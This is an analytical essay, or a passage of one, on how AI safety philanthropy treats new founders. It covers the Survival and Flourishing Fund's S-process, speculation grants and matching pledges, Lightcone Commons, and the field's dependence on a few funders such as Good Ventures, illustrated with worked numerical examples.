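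The claim that more people would try is plausible, but it is harder to know whether many of the additional founders would be good. Suppose 100 people currently try to found organizations and 10 of them are good. Easier funding brings in another 100, of whom only 4 are good. A fund that judges 80% of applicants correctly will make about 22 additional grants and support about 3 more good founders. It will spend about $175,000 per additional good founder if each grant is $25,000, or about $1.05 million if each grant is $150,000.

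The argument can therefore hold even if the newcomers are much weaker on average, provided the first grants are small and failures do little harm. The additional founders might also be better than in this example. An uncertain search for money may deter some of the best candidates, because people with excellent jobs have the most to lose from it. But $25,000 would replace only a month or two of pay for a senior engineer at an AI company. It is more likely to persuade people early in their careers, whose inexperience worried Cotra.

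Reliable funding may matter more than the size of the grant, and the Long-Term Future Fund had trouble providing it. Its median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, which is respectable for part-time managers. But when money ran short in 2023, Bergal put the weakest 40% or so of the grants that had met the bar on hold, and not every applicant knew. One had waited four months and emailed twice without a reply. A founder who had quit a job expecting quick funding would have been in serious trouble. A full-time team should answer faster, but it also needs money in reserve to make funding reliable.

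It is also less clear than in 2017 that small grants are hard to get. BlueDot Impact's grants to new projects cover most of the new fund's usual range, and Parikh mentioned the growth of other funders' programs as a reason to stop. The Transformative AI Fund may still reach people these programs miss, especially because anyone can apply at any time without an introduction. It could find out by asking grantees where else they had applied and what they would have done without the grant.

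The old fund's records could provide a better test. Its managers scored proposals, and in 2023 they delayed a large group that they would otherwise have funded. Somebody could count how many founders just above and just below that temporary cutoff had a working organization two years later. If most of the delayed founders went ahead anyway, early money mattered less than EA Funds believes. The comparison would be imperfect, because some delayed applicants later received grants and few of them may have been founders.

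EA Funds offers no data of this kind for its claim about founders. It also declined to promise specific response times at launch. It expects to publish its first quarterly report, with an update on its performance, before the end of 2026, and has asked people to judge the fund by those reports rather than by its opening announcement. Figures on response times and grant sizes would show whether attempts had become faster and less expensive. To show that such attempts produce good founders, the fund would also have to track the people it narrowly declined.

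## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process treats new applicants

Each of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Recommenders controls a share of the donor's money in a simulation, so a founder may need to convince only one of them. The result is similar to that at the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers tended to approve a grant when one of them was very excited about it. But the founder first has to get an application into a round, which is harder for a team that is not yet a legal entity.

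### Getting into a round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes applications all year and considers them in rounds that last about six to eight months. A nonprofit applicant must have charity status or a host that has it. A company must have incorporated and opened a bank account, and the fund can normally support companies only in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Independent researchers need an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply. A founding team with only a plan therefore needs a charity to agree to host it before it can apply.

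Before its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund referred projects without an institutional home to Survival and Flourishing Projects, a separate program that offered smaller grants and service contracts (*SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*). In its current answers to applicants, the fund does not mention that program and declines to suggest other funders (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026).

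Many newcomers find a sponsor. About twenty of the groups that received their first grant from the fund in 2026 took the money through another charity. We don't know how many teams looked for a sponsor and failed, because those teams could not apply.

Every application is also a request for a speculation grant, a quick early grant that Speculators can approve. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the Speculators. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval, and approval guarantees them a place in the round. More than 95% of the applications that Recommenders evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. Recommenders can add an application without one, but rarely do.

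Speculation grants help a founding team that could not survive eight months without income. But they also mean a newcomer usually has to convince two people, a Speculator and then a Recommender. The fund gives no feedback to applicants it turns down, so they will not learn which of the two was unconvinced, or why.

A little more than half of the speculation grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed for 2025 were for $50,000 or less. In seven cases, the Speculators gave a group more than the Recommenders later thought it should get, by a total of $0.59 million in a round of almost $35 million. That is a small sum to pay for faster funding, although it leaves out any group that received a speculation grant and then no recommendation. The gap for a single group can still be large. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a speculation grant of $480,000 to one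 laboratory at the Australian National University, while the round itself supported only $32,000.

When a round ends, the fund settles the speculation grants and repays the Speculators' budgets. It would be natural for the fund to repay more for grants that the Recommenders endorse. If it does, Speculators have a reason to guess what the Recommenders will like. That guess is easiest to make about a group that has done well in earlier rounds and hardest to make about a strange proposal from an unknown applicant.

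### From ratings to grants

The fund and its donors invite a partly new group of Recommenders for each round. Of the twelve in 2025, six were in the Main Track. Three were in the Fairness Track, which looks for ways to use AI to help disadvantaged people, and three were in the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to prevent concentrations of authority.

People who know the field well enough to judge applicants often have ties to some of them. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were Main Track Recommenders in 2025, when MIRI was an applicant. The Main Track recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, while the Freedom Track recommended $1.561 million, as one would expect if Bourgon and Soares took no part in the decision. But the fund's 2024 and 2025 announcements describe no procedure for declaring conflicts of interest, so a rival founder can't tell from them whether the two stayed out of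 it.

Recommenders have to skim every application that received a speculation grant, then choose which ones to investigate. For each application they evaluate, they write a note and draw a marginal value function, which shows how much good the applicant's next dollar would do, given what it has already received. For example, a Recommender might think that a new group's first $100,000 would do a lot of good because it would pay for a trial, but that the next $100,000 would do much less.

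The Recommenders discuss their evaluations in a series of meetings and can revise their functions until the last meeting ends. Tallinn draws similar functions for the Recommenders to show how valuable he thinks it would be to let each one direct more of his money. He and the Recommenders can run the simulation repeatedly to see how the grants would change if, for example, he trusted one Recommender more.

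Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the Recommenders take turns in the simulation. Each gives the next part of their share to whichever applicant they think would use it best, considering what everyone has already given. Tallinn can then adjust the resulting amounts and decides whether to pay them.

### Why one enthusiast can be enough

In an invented example, two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, each direct half of $500,000. An established group and a new one have applied, and either could use the full $500,000 with every dollar doing at least as much good as the first.

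| | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established group | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| New group | 10 | 0 | 5 |

If the fund ranked the applicants by their average rating, the established group would get all $500,000. In the simulation, Ana gives her $250,000 to the new group without having to persuade Ben, who gives his to the established one.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it designed the process to favor grants that at least one Recommender is excited to make over grants that excite all of them. It calls this hits-based giving. Karnofsky had similarly warned that unusual proposals do worse when a funder averages many opinions.

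The drawback is that one mistaken enthusiast is also enough to get a new group funded. Suppose the group is either as good as Ana thinks or as worthless as Ben thinks, and let each rating point represent one unit of good per $10,000. The expected benefit then depends on how likely Ana is to be right.

| Chance that Ana is right | All to the established group | Half to each | All to the new group |
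|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 300 | 250 | 200 |
| 60% | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 80% | 300 | 350 | 400 |

A funder who knew the chance would give everything to one group or the other, so splitting the money is never the best choice here. The split protects a funder who does not know whose judgment is better by guaranteeing that some of the money goes to the wrong group. This is why Tallinn's functions for deferring to each Recommender matter. If he had learned from earlier rounds that Ana was usually right, he could let her direct $400,000, and the new group would get all of it.

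The difference between the S-process and averaging shrinks when groups run out of good uses for money. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate the established group 6 for its first $300,000 and 3 after that. Ana rates the new group 10 for its first $100,000 and 4 after that, while Ben still rates it 0. Ana first gives $100,000 to the new group, and Ben gives $100,000 to the established one. Each then gives the established group another $100,000, bringing its total to $300,000. Ana gives her last $50,000 to the new group and Ben gives his to the established one, so the new group ends up with $150,000. If the fund had averaged their ratings instead, the new group would have received $100,000. A founder therefore gains most from the S-process when established groups could still spend a lot more money well.

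The fund also does some averaging through its Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated adviser that uses the average of everyone's functions. This adviser accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million that the fund recommended in 2025. The three largest amounts went to the research group FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, all of which the fund had supported before. That fits the example, in which the established group wins on the average.

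The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results suggest that its Recommenders disagreed. Of the 88 recommendations listed, 33 (more than a third) had money from only one of the three tracks, and nine had money from all three. Some of this reflects the tracks' different interests, and a Recommender may also have liked a group but found that others had already given it enough. Still, a group could get on the list with money from only one track.

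Recommenders who strongly object to a grant can add an asterisk to it but cannot stop it. The fund recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, even though at least two Recommenders publicly disendorsed it. Only one other recommendation that year had an asterisk.

As at the Long-Term Future Fund, a larger panel is more likely to include someone who is wrongly enthusiastic about an applicant. But managers there spent from a common budget, while a Recommender who backs a bad group has less left for other favorites. This tradeoff should make Recommenders more careful with money, but it does little to protect the field from harmful projects, because the harm a project does is not deducted from a Recommender's share.

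It also matters a great deal which Recommender a new group impresses. The three Freedom Track Recommenders directed $13.99 million in 2025, although the fund had expected their track to recommend only $2 million to $4 million. That is about $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million for each Main Track Recommender and $0.6 million for each Fairness Track Recommender. A new group that impressed only a Fairness Track Recommender was therefore competing for far less money than one that impressed only a Freedom Track Recommender, and no applicant could have known this in advance.

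### What Tallinn wants to fund

Habryka developed the S-process with Tallinn and the researcher Andrew Critch. In *Lightcone Commons*, he writes that Tallinn recruits people he respects who see the world very differently from one another, and gives them a lot of freedom (Habryka, 2026). Most of the money goes to work on aligning, controlling or otherwise shaping superintelligent AI. The rest has gone to causes as varied as longevity research and a campaign for the legal rights of rivers.

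A panel of people who disagree should help unusual founders, since it is more likely to include someone who likes a strange idea. It also makes the outcome hard to predict. Because the panel's members change from round to round, a rejected new group has a real second chance, but an established group faces the same uncertainty while it has staff to pay.

In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own Recommenders and an estimated $2 million to $4 million, to reach work that earlier rounds had tended not to support. Founders in those fields no longer have to compete with AI laboratories for an AI specialist's attention, but the change helps founders of AI safety groups much less. Applicants to the themed rounds still need a charity, host or company, like all other applicants, and must also submit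 a supplementary application.

A themed round can also draw new companies into AI safety. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran one for flexible hardware-enabled governors, devices that could enforce limits on how people use AI chips. Tallinn and two other donors put about $4.1 million into it, according to the fund's grant table. One recipient, the hardware security company TamperSec, had no earlier grant from the fund and received $461,000 in that round, then another $598,000 in 2026. The donors chose the technology first and let applicants compete to build it, so they came close to active grantmaking without having to pick a founder.

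Tallinn has also promised at least $5 million toward a prize for getting leading AI laboratories to start inspecting each other for security risks before they release a model. A prize lets a donor request something specific without choosing who should do it, but a new organization would need other funding until it won.

### Two hundred applications in thirty hours

Mowshowitz, a writer and four-time Recommender, has described the process more fully than most. He has a personal interest, because Tallinn gave him an unconditional gift of $200,000 in 2024, but he openly criticizes how the 2026 round worked.

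That year, the Recommenders had more than 200 applications to consider, even after the fund removed those without an initial endorsement. The fund expects Recommenders to spend about 30 hours on a round, enough to read each application for about nine minutes. Mowshowitz says he has always spent longer, sometimes several times as long. He still felt short of time, although he already knew many of the applicants. He found it impossible to keep so many applications in his head and thought the process was clearly breaking down.

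He blamed some of this on procedures that split Recommenders' work into small pieces and made them look at every application several times with little benefit. Better software, including AI tools, had helped and could help much more. He also thought Recommenders were trying to answer too many questions with a single number, because the value of the next dollar has to reflect many conflicting considerations.

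A shortage of time hurts new groups more than established ones. A Recommender who evaluated an established group last year can update that opinion in a few minutes, but has to evaluate a new group from scratch. The obvious shortcuts are to rely on a familiar name, a friend's recommendation, or a type of project that has worked before, and all of these favor applicants who are already known.

Some evidence suggests that Recommenders as a group have favored familiar kinds of organizations. Mowshowitz notes in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, his account of the 2021 round, that most of the money went to organizations that explicitly identified with effective altruism. Those may have been the best applicants, and an organization that identifies with the movement can still be new. But founders from outside the movement would have had reason to worry about their chances.

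Recommenders must at least skim every application, which protects unknown founders whose proposals would otherwise go unread. Several people will at least glance at each proposal, and a Recommender who sees something exciting can look further.

By 2026, good applicants were also competing for too little money. Mowshowitz thought the opportunities were much better than before, and would have liked his choices to receive far more than the round could provide. He had written long guides for other donors after the 2024 and 2025 rounds.

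When this happens, recommenders have more good alternatives, so a risky new group needs to be better than before to win the next dollar. However, Tallinn's share of the 2026 Main Round, about $34 million, was by itself larger than the fund's highest estimate of $28 million, so Moskovitz's joining was not the only reason the round exceeded its estimate.

### How many recipients were new to the fund

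The figures below are a rough count based on the fund's grant table and cover the 2026 Main Round. A recipient counts as a repeat if the table lists an earlier grant to the same group, including under another name that the table links to it. Each university laboratory or project counts separately, and two grants to the same recipient count as one. The amounts include matching pledges.

| | First-time recipients | Repeat recipients |
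|---|---|---|
| Number | 52 | 62 |
| Total amount | $22.5 million | $40.7 million |
| Median amount | $230,000 | $510,000 |

New recipients made up 46% of the total and received 36% of the money, so the fund was more open to newcomers than the shortage of time would suggest. Two first-time recipients, Oath Technologies (almost $3 million) and Atlas Computing (almost $2.8 million), received the largest amounts after Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organization. Both received the money through Convergent Research, a charity that the fund had already supported in 2022.

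The count is much less informative about newly founded organizations. One of the first-time recipients was an academic conference in its ninth year. Another was Neo Research, whose money goes through the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a repeat recipient that also got a grant in the same round. Some of the 52 groups had surely just started, but a few may be past grantees with new names.

The fund does not publish how many of the 200 or so applications in the round came from groups new to the fund, so their success rate is unknown. If 60 did, the rate would be about 87%, which would suggest that Recommenders strongly favored newcomers. If 140 did, it would be about 37%, which would suggest that Recommenders favored groups they had funded before.

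The fund's announcements explain the process in much more detail than the individual grants, although the amounts from each of the three tracks show roughly which tracks most favored each grant. Each Recommender may publish their own notes and ratings, as long as they protect their colleagues' anonymity and applicants' privacy. If more of them did so, outsiders could see whether those who backed new groups were making careful bets or following a hunch.

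The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it generally does not track what grantees do after a grant, because other organizations pay out the money and set any reporting requirements. This leaves a gap in the process, since Tallinn is supposed to give more money to Recommenders with better judgment, and the best evidence of their judgment would be what became of the groups they backed. He may well follow some of these groups himself, but a future donor who wanted to know which Recommenders had been right would have to start the research from scratch.

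### Lightcone Commons

In 2026, Habryka opened Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses the same basic method for several donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among the largest donors in the provisional first round, and the Long-Term Future Fund also took part. Habryka expected them to give $15 million to $25 million in total, and planned to hold a round every three months. He promised the first recommendations by about October 22.

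Donors and advisers, whom the platform calls evaluators, each state the order in which they would spend their money. If two donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a donor with $1 million wants a new group to have $100,000, and a donor with $3 million wants it to have $150,000. The smaller donor pays $25,000 of the first $100,000 and the larger one pays $75,000. The larger donor then pays the last $50,000 alone.

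The process gives donors less reason to hold back in the hope that others will pay, as the Long-Term Future Fund's agreement over David Krueger's laboratory did. They can see what everyone else plans to do, adjust their own plans, and approve the final list together. A donor who then fails to pay within two months may never take part again.

Founders can apply without a charity, a company or a sponsor. The platform can itself sponsor an individual's charitable work, and donors can also fund work that is not charitable. Founders who have not yet incorporated can therefore ask some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donors for money without first meeting that fund's legal requirements. The application has only four required sections, and Habryka imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and another site, so some founders did not have to write a new one.

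Habryka also dropped the rule that an applicant needs a speculation grant to compete on equal terms. Someone who works on the S-process pointed out that Recommenders can already make exceptions. Habryka welcomed this but said he would not feel comfortable telling applicants that speculation grants were meaningfully optional. The platform has its own quick grants, which individual grantors can make from a budget that a donor gives them. If the next round funds the same project, the first part of that money repays the grantor. Habryka hopes that in later rounds, most successful applicants will get some money within one or two weeks of applying.

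Evaluators do not have to review every application. Mowshowitz, who agreed to be an evaluator in the first round, plans to skip proposals outside his main interests. This should give him time to judge the others properly, including the unfamiliar ones. But if a founder's subject interests none of the evaluators, the screening team, which reads every application, may be the only people who read the proposal. Evaluators can also recommend groups that have not applied, which helps founders they already know about.

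Past opinions of an applicant may come to matter more at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because evaluators in future rounds will be able to read earlier comments if the commenters made them widely visible. These comments could save evaluators from repeating an investigation and warn them about problems that small funders often miss. They could also hurt an inexperienced team that made a poor first impression and applied again three months later, before it had had much time to improve.

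Evaluators earn 2% of the money that donors direct through them, and the platform takes another 3%, with lower fees for large donors. An evaluator would earn the same $20,000 whether they recommended $1 million for one established group or $50,000 for each of twenty founding teams. Investigating the twenty teams would take far more work, and the fee gives evaluators no reason to do it. They may do it anyway, because they care about the results or because donors will trust them more if they find good projects that others have missed.

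Mowshowitz's main argument for Lightcone Commons is that without help, the new donors expected from the AI companies will make safe, easily understood choices. He thinks they will tend to overlook small or strange projects, or give very little for years. He is probably right that busy people with no experience of philanthropy would rather fund a group with a track record. The platform lets them delegate the choice to an evaluator, who may or may not favor new organizations, and it gives nobody a veto over other people's grants. Its effect on founders will depend on which evaluators the donors trust.

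## Dependence on a few large funders

Funding is concentrated when a field or an organization depends on very few sources of money. Founders who impress an evaluator at Lightcone Commons, for example, may still depend on Tallinn's or Moskovitz's fortune. A funder can also concentrate its own spending on a few grantees. These problems do not always occur together. A funder could supply most of a field's money through a thousand small grants, so that no grantee received much but nearly all depended on the same donor.

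### How concentrated the money is

Benjamin Todd wrote in late 2024, after advising the Survival and Flourishing Fund, that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures (*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*). He left out spending by governments and companies, and did not show a calculation. Any figure for the whole field is an estimate, because nobody publishes a complete account of AI safety philanthropy.

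Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that the organization and Good Ventures supply "a concentrated share" of the money, but gives no percentage. It estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, half of which is $225 million to $375 million. The $168 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 is less than half, but it may not include policy grants, so Todd could still be right.

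Coefficient Giving still appears to dominate AI safety funding, based on a crude count for 2026. It expected to commit over $1 billion, about two-thirds of the combined total for four funders. According to Manifund, the giving total on the website of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, rose by $177 million in the first half of the year, and Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million. If Longview kept up that pace, the two would give about $450 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Main Round added $64 million. The count leaves out other donors, includes money that may have gone to other causes, and treats multi-year commitments as if they were for one year.

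| Kind of concentration | Figure | Share of what | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source for the field | More than 50% from Good Ventures | Philanthropic AI safety funding, as Todd estimated it | Late 2024 |
| One source for an organization | 100% from Coefficient Giving | Resolution's funding when it announced its grant | July 2026 |
| A few grantees of one funder | 24% to the five largest recipients | The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34.33 million in recommendations | 2025 |

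Resolution is an extreme case, but Todd thought that groups supported by Good Ventures often got 80% of their funding from it. Outsiders cannot calculate this share for most groups. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists at least $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026, but calculating a percentage would also require Epoch's total income.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 24% for five recipients is probably lower than the equivalent figure for Coefficient Giving. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's grants or recommendations for just three recipients, Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch, came to about $300 million, or roughly 30% of the $1 billion it expected to commit. If total funding is growing, founders have less to fear from this kind of concentration than from the other kinds, because a large grant to Redwood does not then take money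 away from a new group.

### A refusal from the largest funder

If one funder supplies most of the field's money, its refusal can end even a good project. Todd wrote that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on digital sentience, high school outreach, and the rationality community, which includes MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure. He guessed that many groups in the categories Good Ventures did not fund, or only partly funded, had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that their applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as those of other groups.

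A founder cannot overcome this kind of refusal by improving the proposal. Suppose a project would do twice as much good per dollar as the weakest one Good Ventures is willing to support. It will get funded if other funders' bar is 1.5 times as high as Good Ventures', but not if it is three times as high, even though the project is better than many that Good Ventures funds.

Coefficient Giving made a similar claim in October 2025. It said it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. Some of these grants were outside Good Ventures' scope, and the recipients of others would benefit from having a different donor. For example, it thought a conservative policy group gains influence from having identifiably conservative funders, and a group working on European policy gains influence from having European ones.

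This is an unusually frank admission that the largest donor leaves some of the best opportunities to others. But Coefficient Giving was also trying to attract donors, and it did not show how it arrived at the figures. The figures describe selected opportunities, so they don't imply that the average outside donor does two to five times as much good. The argument about identity is much stronger for policy groups than for a laboratory that studies neural networks, since few people will judge the laboratory's experiments by its donors' politics.

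Coefficient Giving said that one of its mistakes was being slow to act on its view that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had paid for some of this work in the meantime. A founder's technical project may have survived that period only because someone outside Coefficient Giving disagreed about priorities.

Todd also thought Open Philanthropy could easily miss new organizations that needed less than $250,000. He suggested that smaller donors act as "angel donors", who find such groups early and later pass them on for a larger grant. EA Funds wants its new fund to play much the same role. This helps founders, but if small donors measure success by whether the largest funder later makes a grant, they will prefer projects they expect that funder to like. Founders who disagree with that funder will then again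 have trouble getting funded.

### How one grant affects other donors

A large early grant can reassure other donors, because someone has investigated the founders and is confident enough to fund them. It can also discourage others from giving, because the group no longer seems to need the money. Both effects are especially strong for a new group, since donors have little other information about it.

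Open Philanthropy has never had a strict rule about how much of a group's budget it would supply. Karnofsky said it was nervous about exceeding half, but often did so and sometimes supplied 95%. He worried that a group with one funder would be accountable only to that funder and afraid to offend it. Sometimes his staff estimated how much money was available from all the donors who might support a group, then paid Open Philanthropy's share, which was often about two-thirds.

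Limits like these can make an outside donation more valuable. If a funder wants to give more but caps its share of the budget at *s*, each outside dollar allows it to add *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars. That is $1 at a limit of one-half, $2 at two-thirds, and $4 at 80%. Coefficient Giving describes a similar effect, in which a grantee wants only a minority of its money from one source, so a dollar from elsewhere allows about one more from Good Ventures. It has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

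If a funder strictly limited itself to half of a group's budget, a new group whose only other money was $100,000 from friends could have a budget of no more than $200,000, even if the funder thought it should have $2 million. A strict limit would protect established groups from dependence but keep new ones small. Open Philanthropy's flexibility was probably better for founders than the strict limit many people believed it had.

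Crowding out is easiest to see when two funders consider the same project at once. An anonymous grantee described receiving a $200,000 speculation grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund while discussing a larger grant with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy then confirmed a grant for the lower of the budgets they had discussed, minus the $200,000. Open Philanthropy broke no promise, and a grantee with no good use for more money would have had no reason to complain. But the speculation grant in effect freed $200,000 for Open Philanthropy to spend on its own priorities.

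Habryka's approach to this problem is for each of two funders to pay half of the amount it thinks a group should have. If he thinks the group should have $300,000 and the other funder thinks it should have $500,000, the group gets $400,000. Neither funder can then make the other's grant pointless. Founders also have less reason to hide an application to one funder from the other, as they might if every dollar they reported reduced their grant by a dollar.

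An organization can have many donors and still depend on the judgment of a few people. Coefficient Giving said in 2025 that it advised more than 20 individuals on AI safety. If they all followed its recommendations, a group they funded would be less vulnerable to losing one donor, but a founder whom Coefficient Giving had misjudged would be no better off. Coefficient Giving also directed donors to Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and said it was glad that both gave independent advice.

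When Coefficient Giving defines a project, recruits a founder and supplies all the money, the new organization may start with most of the funder's assumptions. It can still do excellent work, but it adds less variety of opinion to the field than one whose founder had to persuade a skeptical donor.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's partial separation

In 2022, Open Philanthropy provided 40% of the money for the Long-Term Future Fund and 84% of the money for the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement. Zhang, writing as Linch (2023), gave these figures in an appeal for donations. Open Philanthropy also covered all the operating costs of EA Funds, which included both funds.

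The two organizations shared people as well as money. The chairs of both funds worked at Open Philanthropy under Claire Zabel, a senior program officer. Zabel also regularly advised Parikh, who ran EA Funds, and sat on the board of the charity that housed it. A founder Open Philanthropy had turned down might therefore have applied to a fund whose chair worked there.

In August 2023, EA Funds announced that the chairs would step down and Parikh would report to a different board member. He hoped the change would make small and medium-sized projects less reliant on one funder, make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and let EA Funds support work that Open Philanthropy found less promising. Open Philanthropy had proposed separating the two organizations, partly so that a mistake by one would do less harm to the other's reputation.

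Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match. For six months, it would give each fund $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. If the Long-Term Future Fund raised the $1.75 million needed for the full match, Open Philanthropy would supply two-thirds of the combined money, compared with the 40% it had provided in 2022. By that measure, the fund became more dependent on Open Philanthropy during the separation.

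But the match gave other donors more control over how much the fund received. According to Linch, an extra dollar from the public could previously have led Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less. Under the match, that donation would bring the fund $3. Zabel said the match was meant to amplify the judgment of people outside Open Philanthropy, and that nobody should take it as a strong endorsement. She excluded donors who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give the wider field more than $20 million, because she did not want the funds to depend more on other large donors.

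The funds' independence from Open Philanthropy had limits. Open Philanthropy would match donations only if the funds kept operating broadly as they had before. Its employees could still be ordinary fund managers, though probably not chairs. Parikh told a commenter that the funds would make some decisions differently from Open Philanthropy but would not deliberately choose grants it disliked. This is sensible, because if the funds chose grants in order to oppose Open Philanthropy, its views would still determine their decisions.

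A funder that wants to become independent has to find new donors before it can support as many founders and other applicants as before. Parikh expected the Long-Term Future Fund to receive about $120,000 a month from the public, or $360,000 with the match, while it had enough good applications to spend $1 million a month. Unless donations increased, it would have to turn down or delay $640,000 worth of good projects each month.

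The Long-Term Future Fund had used its whole match by December 21, 2023, more than a month before the deadline, while the EA Infrastructure Fund had received only $1.3 million of a possible $3.5 million. This suggests that the Infrastructure Fund, the more dependent of the two, also had less support from other donors, which a fixed grant from Open Philanthropy had helped to conceal. One commenter had called the two funds a "slush fund" for friends of Open Philanthropy and its partners, but admitted this impression might be outdated or unfair. True or not, such impressions make it harder for a dependent fund to attract the other donors it needs.

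### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges in its 2025 round, where they made up $9.7 million of the $34.33 million it recommended, or about 28%. The fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* says the pledges should bring in more donors, make grantees less dependent, and let others help decide how much a group receives.

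Applicants choose how much they want as an ordinary grant before matching starts, and the size of the match, which ranges from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar in the fund's examples. Suppose a new group asks for $100,000 as an ordinary grant and a one-to-one match on the next $100,000. If the advisers recommend $200,000 but the group raises only $20,000 by its deadline, it will receive $120,000 from the donor and have $140,000 altogether.

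The fund gives extra weight to applicants who accept a match, because their grants should attract more money. It first calculates the value of what each group would receive without matching. It then estimates the value with outside donations included, allowing for how much of the pledge the group will probably claim. Finally, it multiplies the Recommenders' ratings by the ratio of the two values.

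This could favor established groups. Suppose an established group and a new one both request the arrangement above, and every dollar does equal good. If the established group can claim 90% of its pledge, it will have $280,000, including $90,000 from other donors, and its multiplier will be 280/200, or 1.4. If the new group can claim only 30%, it will have $160,000, and its multiplier will be 0.8. The match would lower the new group's rating unless it could claim at least half of the pledge. The fund may prevent such a drop, since it tells applicants that accepting a match will increase their weight. It also warns that the details may change.

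Founders can protect themselves by asking for the minimum they need as an ordinary grant and a match only on the rest. Matching money can take a while to arrive because the fund checks donations after each quarter, and a group can't claim any until it has earned at least $10,000 of it. A speculation grant is a better source of money for next month's salaries.

The pledges may bring in less new money than the multiplier suggests. A donation counts even if the donor had promised it before the announcement or has never heard of the match. An established group can therefore claim matching money for a gift it was going to receive anyway. Applicants can choose to exclude regular donors from the match, but doing so makes the matching money harder to claim.

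Money from Tallinn, or from groups he funds, did not count toward the pledges in 2025 because he was the round's donor. Gifts from other foundations do count, so a group could claim its whole pledge with a single grant from Coefficient Giving. That would help the group by giving it a second funder, but the field would still depend on the same few wealthy donors. The pledges diversify funding more when a founder uses them to persuade people to give to AI safety for the first time.

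### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund distributed money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. In 2022 it set out to launch new projects through an open call for applications and regranting, in which people outside the fund choose how to spend part of its money. These methods can help an unusual founder because several people with different opinions can each approve funding.

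Having many regrantors could not protect the FTX Future Fund's grantees when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Two founding teams might have won over different regrantors, but both depended on money from the same exchange. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also had many advisers and one source of money in 2025, when its twelve Recommenders all advised Jaan Tallinn. His money is safer than FTX's turned out to be, but having twelve Recommenders would not have protected grantees if he had stopped giving.

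Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how Bankman-Fried's mismanagement and fraud hurt nonprofits that had counted on promised grants. Some recipients also faced clawbacks, which are demands to return money that the Future Fund had already paid. A new group is especially vulnerable to both because it usually has no reserves. Suppose it spends $50,000 a month and its funder fails after four months. If the funder had paid $600,000 in advance, the group would have $400,000 left, enough for eight more months. With quarterly payments of $150,000, it would have only $100,000, enough for two. But the group paid in advance could face a clawback of the full $600,000, including the $200,000 it had already spent.

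The crash also hurt people who had never taken the Future Fund's money, such as the applicants who had to wait while Cotra dealt with the emergency. Linch thought it had also reduced donations to the Long-Term Future Fund by leaving other organizations short of money. Founders applying in 2023 therefore faced more competition for less money.

FTX is an extreme example of this risk because few donors commit fraud. Good Ventures' withdrawal from the categories Todd listed is a more ordinary one. Good Ventures has supported AI safety for about ten years and plans to keep increasing its giving. But groups in those categories lost access to the field's largest donor because its priorities had changed, even though its fortune was intact.

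### The advantages of one committed funder

Founders still have good reason to accept a large grant from a single donor. In 2023, Zhang argued that quick funding saves people with good projects from spending much of their time fundraising. That time is most valuable at the start, when founders may be the only people who can hire staff, set priorities and do the work.

An invented example shows how much protection more donors provide. A new group needs $1 million a year and can get it from one donor or from five who each give $200,000. If each donor has a 10% chance of withdrawing, the expected loss is $100,000 either way.

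| Donors | What the group can survive | Chance that it closes |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any loss short of its only grant | 10% |
| Five, independent | Losing one donor | 8.1% |
| Five, independent | Losing two donors | 0.9% |
| Five, with a shared 5% risk | Losing two donors | 5.1% |

Having five donors greatly reduces the risk of closure if the group has the reserves to survive losing two of them, but hardly reduces it otherwise. Building up reserves or finding cheap ways to cut spending can therefore matter as much as finding more donors. In the last row, a single event has a 5% chance of making all five donors withdraw, so more than half of the original risk remains.

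If each donor takes three weeks of the founder's time, raising money from five donors would take fifteen weeks instead of three. The extra twelve weeks are about a quarter of a working year, which is a lot of time to spend on reducing a 10% risk in the first year, especially if a delay would make the work less useful. Raising money from several donors becomes more reasonable once other employees can do the research while the founder looks for funding.

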